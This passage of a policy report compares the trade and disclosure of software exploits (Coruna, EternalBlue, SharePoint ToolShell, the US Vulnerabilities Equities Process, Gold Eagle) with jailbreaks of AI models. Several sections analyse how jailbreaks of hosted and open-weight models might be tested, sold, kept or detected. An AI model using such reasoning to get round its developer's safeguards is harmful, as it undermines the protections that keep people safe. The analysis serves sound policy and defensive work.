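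The evidence that this team was Trenchant's is weaker. It comes mainly from two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools. They told the news site TechCrunch, anonymously, that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes their account and also quotes Rocky Cole of the phone-security company iVerify. Cole thought the kit had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled other code publicly attributed to the US government. Google adds that the developers' notes are in native English, which fits Trenchant but also many other firms. Neither Google nor Kaspersky names a developer. On this evidence, Trenchant probably wrote at least some of Coruna.

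Williams may not have leaked the kit. Prosecutors have never said what his eight components were, or whether they were for iPhones. The dates fit, because the version Google recovered was built in late 2023 or later and Williams was selling until 2025, but they fit a leak by another employee or a customer equally well. Eight components could account for 23 exploits only if some contained several, which is possible since Trenchant sold tools both whole and in parts. Google says it does not know how the kit spread. It also does not name the surveillance company, so the first user Google saw could have been a legitimate customer of the kit's own developer.

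Coruna's developers very likely meant it for a few customers, but thieves ended up using it on the general public. However the kit reached them, the case is a warning to anyone who keeps a stockpile. Leaks from governments' own stockpiles have led to even larger attacks on the public.

### Could anyone sell a jailbreak this way?

Williams's buyer paid for code that worked reliably, could be tested before purchase, and would keep working for months. Jailbreaks of hosted models are less reliable, harder to test before purchase, and stop working sooner.

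An exploit is reliable when it works nearly every time on a known version of the software. Coruna's developers achieved this by having the kit check the phone first and choose a matching exploit. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards can also make the answers worse, as Anthropic's tests found. Buyers can also confirm that an exploit has opened a phone much more easily than they can confirm that a model's answer to a dangerous technical question is correct, especially if they lack the knowledge to check it. A universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact would come closest to a reliable exploit.

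Testing is a bigger difficulty, because a buyer would have to test a jailbreak of a hosted model on the developer's own servers. Operation Zero could try Williams's code on a phone in its own office without the phone's maker knowing. A careful buyer of a jailbreak would want to try many requests, and each one adds to the risk that the developer will notice the technique and block it. The seller could offer saved transcripts, but those are easy to fake. In both trades, a dishonest buyer can keep what it has tested and refuse to pay, so the seller depends on the buyer's reputation. The loss may be worse with a jailbreak, because the technique can be short enough to memorise.

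Exploits and jailbreaks differ most in how long they keep working. Apple's patch in January 2024 reduced Coruna's value, but the kit still worked on every phone without the update, which made a second-hand market possible. A complete repair to a hosted model leaves no unpatched copies to attack, so the jailbreak has no resale value. Repairs to models are often incomplete, so a seller might rework the technique and keep selling it, but the customer would then be paying for the seller's skill. That would resemble Williams's monthly support fee without the large upfront payment.

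Such a sale could still be possible with staged payments, such as a weekly fee for as long as the jailbreak worked, which would protect the buyer against a sudden patch. The seller would then carry nearly all the risk and would probably ask for a high weekly rate or refuse. People do offer jailbreaks for sale, but these offers don't prove that anyone has bought one, just as Operation Zero's $20 million offer didn't prove that a sale took place.

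The holder of a jailbreak could also sell its output and keep the technique secret. In the exploit trade, the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, according to a US indictment that Ellis cites. Its customers received the contents of the account and did not need to see the exploit. Someone with a good jailbreak could likewise answer clients' questions for a fee, without handing over the technique for testing or losing exclusivity. But the clients could not easily check the answers, and the seller would have to send every harmful request from accounts that the developer might be watching.

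With an open-weight model, buyers can test a jailbreak in private and do not have to worry that it will be patched. But they can just as easily search for jailbreaks themselves, which limits what they would pay someone else for one.

The weak market for jailbreaks both hinders and helps well-resourced attackers. A government can buy an iPhone exploit that has passed a test from a broker, but to get a jailbreak of a leading hosted model, it would more often have to employ people to find one and keep finding replacements. Those people may find more jailbreaks than they need. Because the government would have little prospect of selling the surplus, it would lose less by keeping it than a firm like Trenchant would lose by leaving exploits unsold. But the jailbreaks it keeps could become worthless overnight, whereas Coruna's exploits lost value slowly enough for later users to profit from phones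 for which Apple had already offered fixes.

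## How governments decide to keep or disclose flaws: EternalBlue and the US process

The most damaging known leak from a government's stockpile was EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA had kept secret for years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and by the end of June others had used it in two worldwide attacks. The US government already had a procedure for deciding which flaws to keep secret, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), and published a revised version that November.

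### From secret tool to worldwide attack

EternalBlue used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. An attacker who could reach a vulnerable computer could run code on it without a password or a click from the user. The NSA used the exploit for more than five years, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017). The agency thought the flaw was so dangerous that it debated telling Microsoft, but it kept using the exploit during the debate.

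The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that the Shadow Brokers had the exploit. Microsoft then released a patch and rated the flaw critical. NSA officials did not tell the outside world how serious the flaw was, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
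| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins | 59 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack begins | 105 |

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded payment and copied itself to other machines. It reached more than 150 countries and hit hospitals and major corporations, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Criminals had been using the same flaw since April to mine the cryptocurrency Monero on other people's computers. The security firm Proofpoint thought that campaign might have been larger than WannaCry.

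NotPetya struck first in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no real way to recover their files. It also stole passwords from the computers it infected and used them to spread to machines that had the patch.

### How much of the damage came from secrecy

Microsoft had released the patch 59 days before WannaCry struck, so most victims could have avoided infection by installing it. The main exceptions were people running Windows XP and other unsupported versions, for which Microsoft offered a free patch only after the attack had begun. Many organisations stayed exposed for far longer. *Microsoft sounded alarm two years ago about NSA hacking tool* (Shen, 2019) reported that the warning had gone unheeded in many US public school systems. A former NSA analyst told CyberScoop that he expected spies and criminals to use EternalBlue for years.

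The NSA's secrecy had already done harm by delaying the fix. If the agency had reported the flaw in 2012, Microsoft could have fixed it five years before WannaCry, and most computers in use in 2017 would have had the patch by then. Early disclosure would also have carried a risk, since criminals study patches to learn what they repair, and Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks rise steeply once a flaw is public. But those criminals would have had to write their own exploit, whereas in 2017 they got a finished one that a leading intelligence agency had relied on for years.

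WannaCry needed both a ready-made exploit and many unpatched computers, and it would have been much smaller if either had been missing. So nobody can sensibly divide the damage between secrecy and slow patching.

The NSA lost EternalBlue through theft, a risk that RAND's rediscovery rates leave out. Suppose an agency holds 50 flaws and outsiders independently find 6% of them a year. The agency loses about three a year, one at a time, and often to a researcher who reports the flaw to the software's maker. A thief can take all 50 at once, along with working code to exploit them. Officials who review flaws one by one can easily underestimate this danger, because it depends on how many other exploits are stored in the same place.

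### How the US process works

The government created the VEP in 2010 and kept its existence classified until 2014. That year Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw and exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied the report and described the process in support.

For the first few years the process existed mainly on paper. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, recalled in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed its flaws, and did so internally. If the NSA had been using EternalBlue for more than five years by early 2017, it had the tool by early 2012, so other agencies probably had no say when it first decided to keep the flaw. It is not publicly known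 whether they reviewed it later.

The current rules are in the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the VEP charter. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The process starts when an agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency sends a secretariat run by the NSA a description of the flaw, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies, and they have five business days to claim an interest and to agree with the recommendation or object to it.

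If the agencies cannot settle an objection among themselves, the case goes to the Equities Review Board. Its ten members are the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through Defense and the FBI through Justice. The board votes if it cannot reach a consensus. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

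When the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it should tell the maker within seven business days if possible. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it has to reconsider after a year, or sooner if the government learns that somebody else is exploiting the flaw. The board can also choose something in between, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw, or advising selected organisations on how to protect themselves without telling them what the flaw is.

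The charter sorts the board's considerations into four groups:

- **Defence.** This is the longest group. Members ask how widely people use the product, what access an attacker needs, how much harm the flaw can do and how likely others are to find or acquire it. They also ask whether the maker would produce a patch, how many users would install it, and whether attackers would learn from it in the meantime.
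- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations.** Members ask what the flaw is worth against important targets, whether the agencies have another way to get the same result, and whether disclosure would expose sources or methods.
- **Commerce.** Members ask how industry would react if it learned that the government had known.
- **International partnerships.** Members ask the same about foreign governments.

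The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, but it gives no weights or scores. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. Even Microsoft struggles to work out how many medical devices or bank machines contain a given piece of its code, and she doubts the government can do better.

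Some flaws do not go through the normal review. The 2010 charter exempted any flaw that an agency had bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar understanding. The 2017 charter says only that such agreements may restrict the government's decision, and leaves the details to a classified annex. Agencies must still report the exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have.

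This exception weakens the process where it is most needed. A broker insists on a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same exploit to other customers, so other buyers are most likely to have the flaws that the government is least free to disclose.

### The 39 disclosures of 2023

Congress required public figures going back to 2018, but only those for fiscal year 2023 appear to be available. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 vulnerabilities disclosed to makers or the public that year. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time, and the board had decided in an earlier year to keep the other 10. The number that makers went on to patch is unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

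The number of flaws the government kept is secret. Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. At that rate, 29 new disclosures would mean the board kept at most about three new flaws that year. But it also released ten flaws it had kept before, which is more than three years' worth at that rate. The board may have been releasing a backlog of older flaws, or it may keep more than the 90% figure suggests. That figure covers only flaws that went through review.

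ODNI did not explain why the board changed its mind about the ten reconsidered flaws. If the board disclosed them because other attackers had started using them, the public would have its first direct evidence of how often rivals find flaws that the US government keeps. But the board might equally have disclosed them because the agencies no longer needed them.

### The argument over keeping flaws

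Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, defended keeping some flaws. In a blog post quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he wrote that the government needs them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked." Rival states would not give up their own exploits in return for American disclosures. Disclosure is also irreversible, and it sets off attacks on people who are slow to patch. A low rediscovery rate strengthens the case for keeping flaws.

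Microsoft argued the opposite after WannaCry, comparing the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Fortune (2017) reported that other technology executives said privately that the government was too willing to risk internet security for the sake of its own attacks. Senior officials defended their handling of flaws without confirming that the NSA had made the tool.

Critics also object to how the government decides. Nobody on the board represents the public, and an aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained that outsiders cannot tell how often agencies that hack outvote agencies that defend. Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* had questioned in 2017 whether every flaw got a review. The charter is a policy rather than a law, so any administration can change it, though the duty to report to Congress is in statute. Jason Healey of Columbia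 University, a former strategist at CISA, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the default changing from disclosing flaws to keeping them.

The intelligence case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest when the flaw is in an obscure product used mainly by the target, and much weaker for an exploit like EternalBlue. EternalBlue was valuable to the NSA because it worked on a huge number of Windows computers without any action by their users, and criminals found it useful for the same reason. A board that gives great weight to operational value will tend to keep the flaws that would do the most damage if leaked.

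### China's reporting rule

A Chinese regulation that took effect in September 2021 requires companies that supply network products in China, including software, to report a vulnerability in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The companies must also repair it. The regulation restricts researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker.

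The VEP covers flaws that the US government has found or obtained, whereas under China's rule the state receives reports of flaws that others have found, usually before a patch exists. Chinese officials could build a stockpile without paying a broker or employing anyone to search for flaws, although each flaw would lose value as customers installed the patch. There is no public record of how often China's intelligence services use these reports, or of any Chinese procedure for weighing disclosure against use.

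A duty to report quickly does not have to work this way. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union has required makers to send an early warning within 24 hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. That duty applies only to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so an official who wanted to hoard them would be collecting flaws that somebody else already knew about.

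### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

The US government also collects flaws that others discover, but reporting is voluntary and the purpose is to get them fixed. It set out to do this on a much larger scale in 2026, as AI models were finding flaws faster than software makers could fix them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse's job is to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first.

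The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July. Officials quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said it was already receiving and checking flaws, and government and industry engineers were working together on fixes. Gold Eagle passes reports to makers through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, notes that it does not replace existing disclosure programmes.

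The order does not formally change the VEP either. It never mentions the process and leaves the agencies' legal powers unchanged. The charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the maker is aware of it, so the board has nothing to decide when a company reports a bug in its own product. But a flaw that a government scan finds in another party's software would seem to qualify for review, at least until the maker hears of it. The order does not forbid the NSA, which helped to set up the clearinghouse, from using such a flaw in the meantime.

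Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) also notes that the announcement did not specify how long findings would stay among the participants, or whether all of them would be shared in the same way. Without these details, companies may hesitate to hand over new flaws, and according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, the programme's success depends on their trust.

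A central collection of unpatched flaws would also be an obvious target for theft, as both the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), from the Washington research institute Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), warn. Gold Eagle would collect flaws to get them fixed rather than to keep them for use, but a thief could still exploit them. The risk is lower than it was with EternalBlue if the clearinghouse holds descriptions of flaws instead of finished exploits, though AI has made it much easier to turn a description into an exploit.

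The volume of discoveries may change the VEP more than the order does. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month, according to FDD. That is over 250 times as many as the government disclosed through the VEP in fiscal 2023. A board of ten agencies cannot debate flaws one by one at that rate. In September, Healey and Daniel (2026) argued in *After the Flood* that the coming flood of vulnerabilities requires changes to the process. Daniel is the former adviser who described the VEP's dormant early years.

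An official who wants to keep a flaw can now argue that disclosure may not get it fixed. *Policy Pulse* reports that by 22 May Anthropic had formally reported 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had patched only 75 and had asked it to slow down. An official who wants to disclose can reply that someone else's AI will soon find the same flaw, so the government would be giving up little. This reply seems stronger for popular software, which many people will scan. Ofonagoro (2026) makes a similar point about the agencies' own supply of exploits in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*. Gold Eagle could help with the backlog by telling organisations what to patch first. Experts in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, acknowledged that benefit but called the government's promises overblown.

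### Would the charter cover a jailbreak?

The VEP was designed for flaws in ordinary software and hardware, but its charter defines a vulnerability broadly. The definition covers any weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A hosted AI model is part of an information system and its safeguards are a kind of internal control, so on that reading a jailbreak exploits a vulnerability.

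But the charter excludes some things from review, including the misuse of a device's available features to make it operate in a non-standard way. A lawyer could argue that a jailbreak fits this exclusion, since the attacker types text into a box meant for text. Jailbreaks also tend to produce a harmful answer without exposing other people's information or interrupting the service.

The requirement that a flaw be "not publicly known" is also hard to apply to jailbreaks, because every developer knows that its models can be jailbroken but may not know about a particular technique. The sensible reading is that each new technique counts separately, just as a new bug in Windows counts even though everyone knows that Windows has bugs. The charter does not settle this, however, and an agency that wanted to keep a jailbreak out of the process could reasonably argue that the requirement excludes it.

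### A jailbreak of an American model

Suppose an NSA team finds a universal jailbreak for a widely used American model that the developer runs on its own servers, and the agency submits the technique for review. The defensive considerations strongly favour disclosure. Millions of people can use the model, and an attacker needs only an account. The charter's points about slow patching hardly apply, because users of a hosted model have nothing to install.

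The board would still have to ask whether the developer could repair the weakness or only block most uses of it. It might also have trouble reaching the right people. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that developers often provide no clear way to report a jailbreak to the responsible team, and that its authors had to rely on personal contacts. The NSA would probably have less trouble with this than an independent researcher.

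An agency would gain little operational value from keeping a jailbreak secret. EternalBlue let the NSA into other people's computers, but a jailbreak gives its user answers in the user's own conversation, so it does not by itself let an agency read what a foreign official has typed into the same model. American agencies also do not usually need a jailbreak to get capable AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the government to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. An agency might still want a jailbreak to get help that a developer refuses to provide under contract, or to study what criminals could do with it, but it could disclose the jailbreak and still study it.

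The commercial considerations favour disclosure too. Executive Order 14409 asks developers to let the government examine powerful models before release, and they would be less willing if they learned it was stockpiling ways around their safeguards. Allied governments whose citizens use the model would object too. The board should therefore disclose in nearly every case. The government also has blunter tools than the VEP. After a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, it issued an export control order that CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called unprecedented.

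### A jailbreak of a foreign model

The charter's first defensive questions, about where people use a product and how much they rely on its security, are misleading when the product is a foreign AI model. They make sense for Windows because the people who run Windows are the ones at risk, but the victims of a jailbreak are usually not the model's users. A criminal in one country could use a jailbroken model from a second country to attack a hospital in the United States that has never used the model, so a board that counted only American users would underestimate the danger to Americans.

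Disclosure is also less likely to work. A foreign developer may distrust a warning from the US government, and the warning could reveal what American testers know and how they test. If the developer is Chinese and its government treats a jailbreak as a product vulnerability, the developer would have to pass the report to the Chinese state under the 48-hour rule. The board could try the charter's indirect route and have someone else tell the developer about the problem.

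A jailbreak for a rival state's model has somewhat more operational value than one for an American model. It could help analysts find out what the model can do without its safeguards. It might become more valuable if a foreign government built the model into its own systems and an American agency could send text to those systems. But if the developer hosts the model, every use of the jailbreak passes through servers that the rival state may be able to monitor.

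Telling the maker of an open-weight model about a jailbreak does little about copies that people have already downloaded. *Public Safety*, by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, notes that the defences developers use on hosted models do not reliably work on those copies. The maker could still use the warning to improve its next release, but publishing the technique would mostly help people who want to misuse the current one. The board would do better to keep the details private and warn the likely victims about what attackers can now do, which the charter allows.

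Keeping that jailbreak secret would harm the public less than keeping EternalBlue secret did, because there is no effective patch to delay. The NSA would also gain much less from the secrecy, because it can remove the safeguards from its own copy of the model by retraining it.

The VEP's timetable is poorly suited to AI jailbreaks. Agencies have five business days to state an interest, and the board reconsiders a kept flaw only once a year unless it learns that others are exploiting it. That pace is reasonable for a Windows flaw that lasts five years, but a developer might replace a hosted model, and so remove the jailbreak, long before the first annual review.

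## How long software stays exposed: the SharePoint attacks of July 2025

Disclosing a flaw to the software's maker does not protect users straight away. In May 2025 a researcher showed Microsoft two serious flaws in SharePoint, its system for storing and sharing documents inside an organisation. Two months later spies and criminals used them to break into hundreds of servers. The flaws affected only servers that customers ran themselves, not SharePoint Online, which Microsoft hosts.

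### From the contest to the emergency patches

Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at the Vietnamese company Viettel Cyber Security, demonstrated the flaws on 16 May at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, according to the timeline in Greenbone's *ToolShell*. His exploit chain, which he named ToolShell, took control of a SharePoint server without a password. The organiser, Trend Micro, paid him $100,000. Microsoft was then responsible for producing a patch, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025).

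Microsoft released patches for both flaws on 8 July, 53 days after the contest. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates attackers' first attempts to as early as 7 July, the day before the patches.

That timing made Dustin Childs, of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, suspect a leak. Microsoft gives some security companies advance details of flaws so that they can prepare their products. Childs explained in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* that the first details go out two weeks before the monthly patches. Red Hot Cyber (2025) lists notices about these flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Babu's *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* reports that Microsoft looked into a possible leak. The matching dates are only circumstantial evidence, because another group could have found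 the flaws independently, especially since the contest had publicly shown that SharePoint could be broken.

On 14 July the German security firm Code White announced that it had rebuilt the exploit, though it published no code. The first attacks that outside investigators could confirm came three days later. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) describes a small wave on 17 July, probably a test, and a much more successful one on the evening of 18 July. More waves followed on 19 July and from 21 July onwards.

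Microsoft attributes the attacks to three groups. Two of them, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, are Chinese state groups that steal secrets. The third, Storm-2603, is probably also based in China. From 18 July, it used the flaws to install ransomware. The Chinese embassy in Washington said China opposes all cyberattacks.

By 23 July, Eye Security had found 396 compromised systems at at least 145 organisations in 41 countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally*. The true number was probably higher, because Eye Security's scan looked for a file that the attackers did not always leave behind. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) mentions reports of breaches at US federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies.

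Microsoft acknowledged the attacks on Saturday 19 July and began releasing emergency patches the next day. The patch for the 2016 edition followed on 21 July, according to the revision log in Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025). In the meantime, Microsoft advised customers to turn on a feature that lets antivirus software inspect requests to the server. CISA, in *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), advised those who couldn't do so to take any internet-facing server offline.

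### Why the first patches failed

The emergency patches were necessary because the 8 July patches had not fully fixed the flaws. The ToolShell attack used one flaw to get past the login and a second to run the attacker's code. According to Kaspersky's *ToolShell*, the patch for the login flaw checked for the known form of the attack, and a trivial change could evade it. The patch for the second flaw left the faulty code in place and only disabled the component that the known exploit had used. This took effect only if an administrator ran a separate configuration step, which Microsoft's guidance for the flaw did not mention.

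The patches of 20 July were better designed. For the login flaw, Microsoft replaced the check for a known attack with a list of what to allow. For the second flaw, it corrected the faulty code. Kaspersky found that this second flaw was almost identical to one Microsoft had patched under a 2020 identifier, and calls the new patch an updated fix for the old flaw. The repair therefore took 12 days counting from the patch of 8 July, or about five years counting from the earlier one.

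Security firms disagreed about whether attackers had needed to bypass the 8 July patches. Sophos' *SharePoint ToolShell vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild* (2025) said they were using a new zero-day. Eye Security at first agreed, but on 29 July it corrected itself, saying that the attacks of 17 to 19 July seemed to have used the original flaws, so servers with the 8 July patch should have been safe from them. heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint* objected that Microsoft had never said that only unpatched servers were breached. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, later counted at least two groups that had used one of the new flaws as a zero-day, and three more that used it after the late-July patches. Most early victims had probably not installed the first patch, but Mandiant's count suggests that some up-to-date servers were breached too.

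The time-to-exploit depends on which attack and which patch are counted. The first attempts came on 7 July, one day before the first patch, which gives a figure of minus one day. Using the first wave Eye Security confirmed gives plus nine. If the flaws are considered unpatched until 20 July, the first attempts give minus 13.

### The four delays

A single figure hides where the time went. In the SharePoint case there were four delays, and each depended on somebody different.

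| Delay | What happened with SharePoint |
|---|---|
| Until the maker learns of the flaw | Ended on 16 May 2025; nobody knows who else had found the flaws by then |
| Until it ships a patch | 53 days |
| Until the patch is complete | 12 days, or 13 for the 2016 edition |
| Until users install it | No clear end |

The first delay depends on whoever finds the flaw, and a government or broker that keeps it secret prolongs it. The second and third depend on the software's maker. Microsoft could perhaps have shortened the third by taking longer over the second, since a more thorough patch in late July might not have needed replacing. But attacks had already begun by 7 July, so waiting would have left every server exposed to them.

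The fourth delay depends on thousands of separate administrators. In the week after the first emergency patches came out, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems, counted just over 9,000 SharePoint servers that attackers could have reached. *Exploit Intelligence Report 2026* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) reports that about ten groups and six ransomware families had used the main new flaw by the end of 2025. Kaspersky expects attackers to keep using ToolShell for years, as they have with EternalBlue.

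The attackers stole cryptographic keys from the servers they entered, and with those keys they could get back in even after the owner installed the patch. Owners of these servers also had to replace the keys.

### What a patch tells an attacker

A patch also shows attackers roughly where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the program before and after the update, a technique called patch diffing. Attackers still have to work out how to reach and use the flaw, but they no longer have to search the whole program for it. Customers who have not installed the update are therefore easier to attack than they were before its release.

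Code White announced its success six days after Microsoft's first patch. It probably used the patch, although it did not say so. AI can speed up this work. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770* (2025) reports that another researcher, Soroush Dalili, used Google's Gemini model to help identify the login flaw. An incomplete patch is especially useful to attackers because it points to a flaw that still exists even on updated servers.

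With open-source software, attackers don't have to compare versions to find the flaw, because the fix is published as readable code. React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used set of web-programming tools, became public on 3 December 2025. Condon and colleagues recorded attacks by 5 December and 236 working public exploits by the end of the month. The first supposed exploit to circulate was written by an AI and did not exploit the flaw, but it wasted a good deal of defenders' time.

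The SharePoint attempts of 7 July came before there was a patch to compare, so those attackers had either found the flaws themselves or learned of them from someone else.

### Has time-to-exploit really fallen below zero?

Google and Mandiant publish the best-known series on time-to-exploit. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates the 2025 mean at minus seven days, which would mean that attackers start exploiting a flaw, on average, a week before the patch. The 2018 figure was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

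| Flaws from | Mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

A mean can fall below zero only if it includes zero-days, because a flaw that attackers first use after the patch always has a positive figure. If the early editions had left out zero-days, adding them later would explain part of the fall.

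The series has included them since at least 2021. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* says the figures up to 2022 cover attacks "before or after" public disclosure. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* uses the same words for 2023, but in relation to the patch instead of disclosure.

The 63-day figure is less certain. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, by Google community manager matthewnichols (2024), says that zero-days were also the majority in past analyses. If that was true in 2018–19, and the mean included them, attackers must have taken more than 126 days on average to use the other flaws. That is possible, but slow enough to suggest that the 63-day figure may have covered only flaws attacked after a patch. The fall from 32 days to minus seven holds whether or not the earlier figure included zero-days.

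Some of that later fall came from a rise in the share of zero-days, from 62% of the flaws studied in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023, according to Breaker Rolfe (2024), in *Google Mandiant*. If each zero-day counts as zero days, the other 38% must have averaged 84 days to give the earlier mean of 32. With the same average but only a 30% share, they would have given a mean of 25. The rise in zero-days therefore accounts for at least seven of the 27 days by which the mean fell, and for more if zero-days count as negative numbers. The rest has to come from attackers using patched flaws sooner, or using zero-days for longer before the patch.

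A mean is also sensitive to extreme cases. Mandiant studied 138 flaws from 2023. In a sample of that size, one flaw like Cisco's, which attackers used for at least two years before the patch, would lower the mean by more than five days unless the analysts removed it. Five days is most of the difference between the 2024 and 2025 means. The number of zero-days that attackers used also stayed within its recent range. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 in 2025, compared with 60 to 100 a year over the previous five years.

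TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that Flashpoint, another security company, found that the average fell from 745 days in 2018 to 44 days in 2025, and that attackers used more than 80% of exploited flaws only after a patch existed. Both firms' averages fell steeply, but their 2025 figures are 51 days apart.

### Most attacked flaws are not new

The spread of cases is more useful than any average. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in 2025. It measures time from the day a flaw entered the public CVE catalogue, which is usually when defenders learn of it.

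Attackers had used 28.96% of these flaws on or before that day, up from 23.6% in 2024. VulnCheck points out that not all of them were zero-days, because an attack on the day of publication may come after the patch. Late cataloguing may also raise the share, because an old flaw that gets its entry only after somebody notices attacks will look as if it was exploited early. VulnCheck itself published the entries for 81 of the flaws.

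The first known attack on 62% of the flaws in VulnCheck's list came more than a month after publication, and on 36% more than a year after. VulnCheck found the overall timing "highly consistent" between 2024 and 2025. Its list includes many small products, such as website add-ons, whereas Mandiant's figures come from flaws its own analysts track. Mandiant's figure of minus seven days is therefore a poor guide to the typical attacked flaw. In most of VulnCheck's cases, an organisation that installed every patch within a month would have patched before the first known attack, provided a working patch existed.

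Most flaws are not attacked soon, if ever. Of 40,085 flaws with 2025 identifiers, attackers had used 422, about 1%, by the end of the year. More than 10,000 had some public exploit code. Administrators are slow to install patches partly because more than a hundred new flaws appear each day and they can't easily tell which 1% attackers will use.

Estimates of how long organisations take to fix flaws vary widely. In a 2026 survey by the software company Automox, half of organisations took five days or more to patch their systems or could not say how long they took, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Mean Time to Breach*. The security firm Edgescan measures how long companies take to repair serious flaws in web applications. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) plots Edgescan's yearly averages at roughly 48 to 76 days, with no clear improvement. Repairing a web application can mean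 rewriting the company's own code, so these figures overstate the time needed to install a patch. But even five days would have been too long for organisations whose SharePoint servers Storm-2603 reached on 18 July, two days before the complete patch was released.

### Which delays apply to a hosted model

An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers has no fourth delay, because users have nothing to install. An attacker with a stock of jailbreaks can therefore rely only on the first three.

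An AI model is also exposed before its developer learns of a jailbreak, and the developer may not notice one, especially if its finder has not yet used it. The model then stays exposed until the developer fixes the problem, although developers have sometimes done this in hours or days, compared with Microsoft's 53 days.

Patch diffing is much harder against a hosted model. The developer does not release its classifiers, so an attacker cannot compare the old version with the new. The attacker can only send more prompts and see which ones fail, which risks alerting the developer. If a jailbreak stops working, its holder can infer that the developer has probably found it or changed something related.

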